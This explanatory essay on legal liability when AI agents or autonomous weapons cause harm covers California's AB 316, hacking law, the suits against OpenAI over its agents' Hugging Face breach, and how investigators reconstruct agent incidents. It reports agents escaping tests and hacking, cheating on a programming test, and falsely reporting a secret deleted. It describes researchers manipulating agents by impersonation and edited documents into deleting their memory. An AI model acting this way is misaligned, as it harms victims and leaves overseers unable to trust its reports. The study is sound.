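A mistake is more useful to a state than force majeure, because it can mean that the state broke no rule in the first place. In one example from the legal literature, a state keeps armed underwater drones at sea with instructions to fire at the source of any attack. Two foreign warships sail lawfully through the state's coastal waters, and the drones misclassify their passage as an imminent attack and sink both.

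The sinking is attributable to the state because its navy operates the drones. The UN Charter bans the use of force except in a few cases, such as self-defence against an armed attack, and nobody had attacked the state. On a strict reading, the state has broken the law, however careful it was.

On a more lenient reading, the state's reasonable beliefs matter. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic suggested in 2020 that international law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake when a state has to react on the spot. For drones that react by themselves, this standard would have to apply to the people who built and deployed them. The state would have a defence only if they could show that they had used good data, tested the drones in realistic conditions and checked how they reacted to harmless ships. It might then not have broken the law, though it might still owe compensation.

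Suppose that an admiral wanted the two warships sunk and had the drones' threshold for identifying a threat lowered the week before. The sinking is no longer an honest mistake, and the state has broken the law. But to the other country, it looks the same as an honest mistake would. The evidence is in the drones' settings and test records, and the state that sank the ships holds both. A clever admiral would also keep the test results from before the change, which would make the navy look careful.

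The burden of proof could therefore decide such a case. A state that has to prove its mistake must disclose its records or lose, but if the victim has to disprove the mistake, a false plea will often succeed. International law has no uniform rule on this. Outside court, the victim has to decide within days whether to retaliate, so a government that really made a mistake has a strong reason to share its data at once. A government that refuses gives others some reason to suspect it, though it may only be protecting military secrets.

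In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the United States pleaded mistake. Crootof attributes the shooting to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew fired despite contradictory data. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Both descriptions can be true, and the difference mattered little for attribution because the ship and crew both belonged to the US Navy. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the families without admitting liability. No court decided whether the mistake was a valid excuse.

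During a war, forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks this rule. Pacholska imagines villagers who flee an attack at night, carry machetes for protection and approach a military base. In one version, a commander confirms the threat with human sentries and approves the shooting. In the other, a fully autonomous gun fires on the villagers. Some lawyers think that any attack on civilians breaks the rule. Others think that directing an attack implies intent, so such a mistake doesn't break it. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in past cases and points out that the dispute is older than AI.

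A state that wins this argument may still have breached its duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the United States would struggle to call the mistake reasonable, whether or not a computer helped make it.

### What an individual answers for

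Criminal liability depends more on a person's state of mind than a state's responsibility does. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack at civilians is a war crime. For most crimes under the statute, the prosecution must prove intent and knowledge, so carelessness isn't enough. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

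Gaeta holds that the person who uses an autonomous weapon always performs the act, even if the weapon hits something that the user didn't choose. A defendant therefore can't say that the machine acted instead, but he can still say that he didn't intend the result. Gaeta acknowledges that the debate has centred on this mental element. This is the criminal-law version of the gap that Sparrow described.

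The gap rightly protects an honest officer. An officer who deliberately used the weapon to kill civilians is in the same position as Northgate's director, and benefits from the gap only if prosecutors can't prove his intent.

A commander who tolerates a known error rate falls in between. Suppose he approves 100 strikes on people picked by a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the rate that the officers gave for Lavender, and that errors are independent. He can expect about ten mistaken targets, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 30,000. He therefore knows that the series will hit the wrong people, even though he can say of any single strike that the target was 90% likely to be right. This makes intent harder to prove for a particular attack than for the whole campaign, if a prosecutor can charge it as a whole. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime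 of attacking civilians, which would weaken the commander's defence considerably, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires more than recklessness.

Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute's rule on command responsibility, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. The commander had effective command and control, or authority, over the forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime, partly because the commander failed to control them properly.
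3. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
4. The commander didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

Because command responsibility covers what a commander "should have known", a commander couldn't escape it just by avoiding the test results. But it applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime, which limits its use against the autonomy defence. A machine can't commit a crime because it can't form an intention, and an operator who honestly trusted the machine may not have committed one either. The commander would then have no crime to answer for under this rule. The rule would help if an operator knew that the system was hitting civilians and carried on, and the commander ignored the reports.

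In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the Minab school and a sports facility, and that these were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so a trial there is unlikely.

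### Whether the law leaves a gap

Gaeta and Pacholska see no special problem in holding a state responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, while Crootof sees a gap in accountability. They disagree less than it seems, because Gaeta and Pacholska mainly discuss whose act it was, and Crootof discusses whether anyone has to pay for an accident. Crootof thinks it is appropriate that people go to prison only if they acted wilfully and that a state is responsible only if it broke a rule. But she thinks these standards together create a loophole, because people accused of recklessness can say that accidents happen in war. Even when a state is responsible, victims may receive no compensation.

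The gap Crootof describes exists without AI. Pacholska's paper supports this by tracing the difficulties to old uncertainties in the law of war. But AI could widen the gap by producing more accidents, and it lets states claim a new kind of accident. Crootof wants a mechanism that compensates civilians for accidents. If states had to pay regardless of fault, blaming the AI would be a weaker excuse, as it is for companies under strict liability, although the sums might be too small to matter to a rich state at war.

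The larger weakness is enforcement. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto action by the UN Security Council. A legal excuse that would fail in court may therefore never be tested there. It can still give other governments a reason not to escalate, as Russia's implausible denials over Crimea did. Poland responded to the drones by asking its NATO allies for formal consultations, which committed nobody to fight and did not require settling whether Russia had given an order.

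### The UN principle and the 2026 talks

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles aren't binding, but the convention works by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States all accepted them. Any of the three would contradict its own position if it blamed an attack on the weapon. In 2022 an expert group under the convention added that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts even when they involve such weapons.

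During a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the conference backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

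The proposal grew weaker over the last two days. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Supporters of a treaty first replaced the word "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November they offered to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia still objected. By half past three the text no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) likewise reports that the convention's 128 parties couldn't agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

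States have therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus, which means any one of them can block it, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. Løvold expects countries that want a treaty to look for one elsewhere. A treaty could make the autonomy defence harder to use if it required states to keep the settings, test results and approval records of their weapons and to show them to investigators after an unexplained attack. A treaty that only repeated that humans are responsible would add little, because the states most likely to need that defence accepted the principle in 2019.

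## Statutes and court cases: is "the AI did it" a defence?

Unlike most international bodies, national courts can make an unwilling defendant hand over its records and pay. If the rival sues Northgate, the result will depend more on what the rival has to prove about the people who deployed the agent than on whether the agent acted alone.

### California's AB 316

California has barred the autonomy defence by law since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would bind both Northgate, as a user, and the company that made the model.

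A second clause still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

Supporters of California's AB 316 thought its main rule was obvious. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that people who profit from AI shouldn't be able to blame the autonomy they built into it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025). The institute didn't want to wait for judges to reach this conclusion, pointing out that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

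Two industry groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that the bill restricted what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The committee replied that the bill did not change the grounds for liability and removed only a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

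If the California Senate Judiciary Committee was right, AB 316 changes little. The committee also knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's, over its chatbot (*AB 316*, 2025). In a letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the bill's co-sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, claimed the more modest benefit of fewer motions and appeals and earlier settlements. The letter compares an AI company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog. But a Californian dog owner is liable for a bite even without negligence, and AB 316 doesn't impose that kind of liability on AI companies.

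Before the second clause was added, an Assembly committee predicted that defendants would say their AI acted unforeseeably, and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then objected that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The legislature added the clause to protect evidence on those subjects, and the opposition ended. The final law therefore expressly permits an argument that the committee had expected it to block.

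### How the excuse could return

Suppose the rival sues Northgate in California for negligence.

1. The rival says that Northgate gave its agent the power to open accounts on other companies' websites, set no limits and tested nothing, and that this cost the rival a weekend's sales.
2. Northgate answers that the agent came up with the fake reservations by itself. AB 316 rules this out.
3. Northgate calls an expert instead, who testifies that no pricing agent had ever been known to reserve a competitor's seats. Northgate argues that a reasonable ticket seller couldn't have foreseen the harm, so it wasn't careless. AB 316 allows this.

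The jury hears much the same story either way. But Northgate has now made its own foresight the issue, so the rival can ask for Northgate's test results, its supplier's warnings and its staff's messages about the agent. If the director ordered the attack, those records might include the order. The argument is much less risky if Northgate is innocent.

Foreseeability also depends a lot on how broadly the court frames the question. Hardly anyone could have foreseen thousands of fake reservations on that website over that weekend, but it is easy to foresee that an agent with a sales target might misuse a power to open accounts. California's courts ask the broader question when they decide whether a defendant had a duty to be careful. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a motorist died after hitting a truck whose driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack. The state's Supreme Court asked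 whether stopping beside a freeway can foreseeably lead to a collision, and it didn't require anyone to have foreseen that particular crash. A jury deciding whether the defendant was in fact careless can look more closely at the details.

Northgate could also blame the company that made the model, because AB 316 lets defendants present evidence that others were at fault. This is dangerous for a guilty deployer, because the developer may hold a copy of the director's instructions.

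AB 316 also doesn't address claims in which the plaintiff has to prove intent, such as fraud. Northgate wouldn't need a defence there, because it could argue that the rival hadn't proved that anyone meant to do harm. The Assembly committee asked how such claims would work when an AI is the source of the harm, but left the question open.

No court appears to have applied AB 316 by early December 2026, so all of this is a reading of the text.

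### Why hacking law fits agents badly

Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, requires intentional or knowing conduct. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Justice Department's policy is also that prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

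Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's breach, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". But the law's intent requirement was written for human offenders, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm thought it could limit the use of hacking laws in some of these cases. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

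This also makes sense of the FBI director's remark about concentrating on people who create models to commit crimes. Those people have the intent that prosecutors need to prove, unlike a company whose test went wrong.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it, and that any repetition is at least "knowing". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Kajunju's view has some merit, since a company with that record knows that further tests will probably produce another incident.

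The company still doesn't know that a particular agent is about to break into a particular business. Lawyers usually call taking a known risk recklessness, and the CFAA requires at least intentional access. I expect Kajunju's argument to work better against a company that learns an agent is inside somebody's computers and leaves it running.

A victim who sues under the CFAA has the same problem as a prosecutor, because the law's civil claims depend on the same offences, but a victim who sues for ordinary negligence avoids that problem.

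### Wilful blindness and innocent agents

Wilful blindness is one of two old answers that criminal law has to people who keep their distance from a crime. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In this civil case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a jury could find this to be wilful blindness.

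Suppose the director told Northgate's agent to take a third of the rival's sales by whatever route, and the agent broke into the rival's booking system. That order alone probably isn't enough. A director who merely fails to ask questions hasn't taken a deliberate step, and may not have thought a break-in was likely. The case is much stronger if the director also switched off the agent's activity reports, or had seen it attack a website in an earlier test. So a deployer who privately tests a vague instruction to make sure it works creates evidence of what they expected.

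Even then, wilful blindness can normally substitute for knowledge but not for purpose, so it isn't enough where a law requires the defendant to have aimed at the harm.

The second answer is the rule on innocent agents, which makes a person guilty of a crime they commit through someone who doesn't know what's going on. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned.

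A director who wanted the break-in is in a similar position, and it doesn't matter much that the agent chose the method. US federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. If a defence lawyer objects that an AI can't be an innocent agent because it isn't a person, a court could treat it as a tool, like a gun.

Both routes still require proof of the director's mental state. A vague order doesn't change that requirement, but it removes the best evidence. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, plaintiffs often prove intent from circumstances, such as the defendant's conduct and presumed knowledge. A prosecutor would have to do the same.

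| Northgate's history | Negligence claim | Hacking charge, if the agent broke in |
|---|---|---|
| The director ordered it | Northgate pays, and may face a claim for intentional harm | Guilty, if prosecutors can prove the order |
| The director set an open target | Northgate probably pays | Depends on proof of purpose or wilful blindness |
| Careless launch | Northgate pays if the harm was foreseeable | Probably not guilty |
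| Careful launch, unforeseeable harm | Northgate doesn't pay | Not guilty |

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors warn that "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them, could shield the people they serve. One difficulty is that employers are normally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, but an AI agent isn't a legal person, so on a strict view it commits no wrong for the employer to be liable for.

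One proposal is that the law give AI agents duties but not rights, and that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders. This would help most against a director who directly orders a commercial model to break the law. It would help less against someone who runs a modified open model or gives instructions that sound lawful.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the breach at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer-access law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking.

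AB 316 may well do that, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST points to the warnings as evidence that it did. LASST alleges in its complaint that agents reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June, and that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. US courts disagree about whether a company "knows" something when different employees each know a part of it. That could matter because the leaders handling the outage hadn't heard about the agents' message board.

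LASST must also show that it suffered a loss itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of working on other projects. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association in a dispute with the insurer Aetna. LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

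The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* described a lawsuit by Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, as unlikely because Hugging Face and the deployer had spent the previous fortnight praising each other. A legal rule against the autonomy defence has little effect if the victim would rather stay on good terms with the deployer than sue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. That prepares the state to answer a defence that AB 316 still allows, that the harm was unforeseeable. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which he can prove without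 showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in.

The state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the accusation of stonewalling. If the accusation is accurate, even a state government with subpoena power has had trouble getting the records that would show who knew what. But it is unproven, and companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires them to hand over.

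Four advocacy groups filed a broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) stresses that agents acted "without human intervention", for example when one submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs emphasise this autonomy to show that the companies can't control their products, which could support a claim of recklessness. A defendant could use the same fact to claim innocence.

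All three suits are at an early stage. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

### Washington

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, but the inquiry doesn't appear to have produced a case yet. The law the FTC enforces fits these cases better than the CFAA does. Under it, a business practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, whether or not anyone intended the injury. Ohm recommended this route to the Senate, along with state negligence law.

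Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law itself. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the main terms of their AI Agent Accountability Act:

- The operator of an agent would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would face both kinds of liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions.
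- Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers.

Roll Call describes the plan for operators differently, as liability for reckless deployment. For Northgate, an open target would still offer some protection if prosecutors had to prove what the director knew the agent would do, but much less if they had to prove only that the director ignored an obvious risk. As 葉 describes it, the bill would also be harder on developers than on operators, since a developer could commit a crime by failing to realise something.

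Other bills deal with civil claims. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* describes the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The rival is a third party because it never bought anything from the company that made Northgate's model.

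The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, AI executives signed a document there agreeing that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and listing controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can sue over it. In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stayed closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's, and talked about competition with China.

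### *Mobley v. Workday*

An older case better shows how a judge might respond to the argument that software made the decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

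Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims continue. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed part of their hiring to Workday, which could make Workday their agent under federal law. She warned that distinguishing software decision-makers from human ones could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

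On this reasoning, the more the software decides, the stronger the case against the company behind it, so arguing that the software acted autonomously would hurt the company's defence. But Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose. The surviving claims don't require intent. They rest on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

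### The European Union's product rules

The EU has gone further than California on claims over defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

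Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's lift company would therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that the lift had changed its own settings. A manufacturer can still escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

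The rules on evidence may matter more. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, so the manufacturer can no longer benefit simply by withholding its logs. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

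The directive would not help Northgate's rival, because it compensates people, not companies, and covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not lost ticket sales. It also targets manufacturers, while Northgate only uses its agent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order some users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

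### Whether strict liability punishes honesty

Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. As in the earlier penalty model, this would make the excuse less profitable, but honest developers would pay for their accidents too. TechNet told California's legislators that unpredictable liability for everything an AI does could discourage companies from investing in AI. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and that the developer, unlike the victim, chose to take the risk and can insure against it. Careful companies should also have fewer accidents, so they would pay less over time.

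The worry about disclosure is harder to answer. Much of LASST's complaint comes from OpenAI's own technical report and the outside investigation that OpenAI allowed, and other companies will have noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owes 5 if anyone connects an incident to the harm, and that the chance of this is 30% if the company keeps quiet. Silence then costs 1.5 on average, while disclosure costs 5. The extra penalty for being caught concealing an incident would have to be about 12 to make disclosure cheaper. If victims could trace 60% of incidents by themselves, a penalty of a little over 3 would be enough.

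One advantage of strict liability over negligence is that it gives a company less reason to hide the cause of an incident once people know about it. A company that admits it missed a warning gives the plaintiff the proof of fault that a negligence claim needs, whereas under strict liability it owes the same compensation whatever the cause. Strict liability might therefore lead to franker explanations but fewer voluntary announcements. A legal duty to report incidents, with a heavy penalty for hiding them, would deal with the drop in announcements.

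Strict liability could make Northgate compensate the rival without anyone finding out whether the director gave the order. A deployer who intended the harm would still have a reason to lie, because prison and punitive damages depend on intent.

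## Incident records: telling intended harm from malfunction, and what errors do to risk estimates

Suppose a court makes Northgate hand over all its records on its agent. The rival's lawyers would have to work out from them whether anyone at Northgate wanted the fake reservations. How often investigators succeed at this determines the chance of proof in the earlier penalty model. It also limits how far anyone can trust published counts of AI incidents, since most entries rest on news reports and company statements, which contain much less evidence than a court would see.

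### What an investigator would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that help explain why an agent did harm. They borrow from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the last mistake. For an agent, the chain includes its training and standing instructions, its task and tools, and the errors it made with them. They don't list a deployer's intent to cause harm among the causes, which makes sense for a method meant to prevent accidents. An investigator who suspects that a deployer is blaming the agent for intended harm can use the same records.

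| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at every level | Whether anyone asked for the harm in writing | Spoken orders, and what a vague target meant |
| Permissions and their history | Who gave the agent the access it used, and when | Whether that person foresaw the use |
| Model version and training changes | Whether a recent change made the harm likelier | Whether somebody took advantage of the change |
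| Action log | What the agent did and in what order | Who wanted the result |
| Repeated runs without a harmful order | How often the harm happens unprompted | Whether it happened unprompted that time |

Several people can write an agent's instructions. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt that told Grok how to respond on a political topic, and called the change unauthorised. Users would not have had that text in their copies of the conversations and could easily have taken the behaviour for a malfunction.

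The date a permission was granted may be its most important detail. If Northgate's agent was given permission in March to open accounts so that it could check competitors' prices, the permission is little evidence of intended harm. Investigators would have more reason to question the director if the director requested it on the Thursday before the holiday weekend. They can also check whether Northgate's other agents have the same access.

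Changes to the model are harder to interpret. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly flattering, and OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused this. An outsider who knew only the version number could explain even less. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to log every change and, after severe incidents, to let investigators run the same version in the same environment.

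Developers also delete records over time. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If the rival needed six weeks to trace the fake accounts to Northgate, the developer might no longer have a copy of the director's instructions.

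### Running the task again

Investigators who have the right model and settings can give the agent the same task many times without any harmful order. If it reserves the rival's seats in 18 runs out of 100, Northgate's story is believable. But the same result would be expected if a director had privately tested a vague target and kept it because it led the agent to reserve those seats.

If the agent never reserves a seat in 100 runs, the true rate is probably below 3%. That counts against Northgate, but only weakly, because an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run will happen about 100 times in a million runs, and every firm it happens to will look suspicious when investigators repeat the task. The investigators can learn more by repeating the task with the suspected order included. If a hint about the rival's seats raises the rate from 0 to 60 runs in 100, a hint explains the harm far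 better than chance does, but someone still has to show that the director gave one.

A successful reconstruction can also mislead, even by accident. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a set of agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

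The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. When they asked one agent to compare notes with another, the conversation ended by itself after about six minutes. When they told both agents to answer each other's messages and add a question, the exchange lasted at least nine days. Agents can therefore loop without further human input once someone has set them up to. An investigator who had seen only the nine-day run might have concluded that the first incident was also a loop.

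### When the record points to the wrong person

In another of the experiments, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. He later added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, though its owner had not told it to. A log with only the link would not have contained the instruction, so investigators need a copy of what the agent read at the time.

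Even a written order in the owner's name may not come from the owner. One researcher changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the change in their existing channel because the underlying user ID was different. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory, its settings and its records of dealings with people. If investigators found an order to attack the rival under the Northgate director's name, they would have to check which account sent it, partly because a guilty director could falsely blame an impostor.

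Outsiders can also get an agent to delete its records, as that researcher did. Investigators can check when the deletion happened and whether anyone had shortened the storage period before the harm. They can also collect the partial records kept on the rival's servers, by the cloud host and by the company that runs the model. Someone who edits Northgate's log has to make it agree with those records, which Northgate can't access.

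Outside copies also help check what an agent says it did. After a researcher pressed Ash to delete an email containing a secret, Ash reset its email program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

Deliberate policy can also look like a malfunction. An agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about censorship in language models or the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model's provider. Any one of these errors could have been a technical problem, but they suspected a policy because the errors came on politically sensitive subjects. Comparing these responses with equally long answers on harmless subjects would make that inference firmer.

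### Targets, private models and confessions

The history in which the agent was given an open target is the hardest of Northgate's to reconstruct, because even a complete and honest record of it contains no order to cause the harm. Investigators have to rely on evidence of what the director knew. They could ask whether any lawful method would have taken a third of the rival's sales in one weekend, and what the director did on first seeing how the agent was doing it. A director who stopped the agent on Saturday morning is in a much better position than one who saw thousands of new accounts in a report and left the agent running until Monday.

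If Northgate ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines, no developer would hold a second copy of the instructions. Northgate could also retrain the model to refuse less, then show investigators the original. Research cited by Shapira and colleagues suggests that such narrow retraining leaves detectable traces inside a model, but investigators would need the altered copy to find them. Without it, they would depend on bills for computing time, the rival's own logs and employees willing to talk.

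Many models write out their reasoning in plain language before they act, and this can be useful evidence of why an agent did something. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote down its plan to cheat on a programming test before doing so. But they also warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model for incriminating reasoning can train it to leave that reasoning out.

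So the agent's reasoning is more useful for finding an order than for ruling one out. If the agent wrote "the director wants those seats blocked", investigators know what to search for, but the director may still have shaped the task even if the agent wrote only about ticket sales. An explanation the agent gives a week later, like the PocketOS confession, is weaker evidence than reasoning recorded at the time.

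### People passing as autonomous AI on Moltbook

The best-measured case of human activity being mistaken for AI autonomy comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity.

Wiz's security review, *Hacking Moltbook*, found that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners. Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) reported that Wiz's Gal Nagli could have posed as any agent on the site and edited any post. These findings show that people could fake autonomous behaviour, but not how often they did.

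Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure that from the timing of posts. Most Moltbook agents wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore took the gaps between each account's posts and calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts erratically scores high. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts over two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

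Li also traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The earliest posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The manifestos came from an account whose timing was in the middle range. The phrase "my human" appeared in the site's own suggestions to agents, and the evidence on secret languages was mixed.

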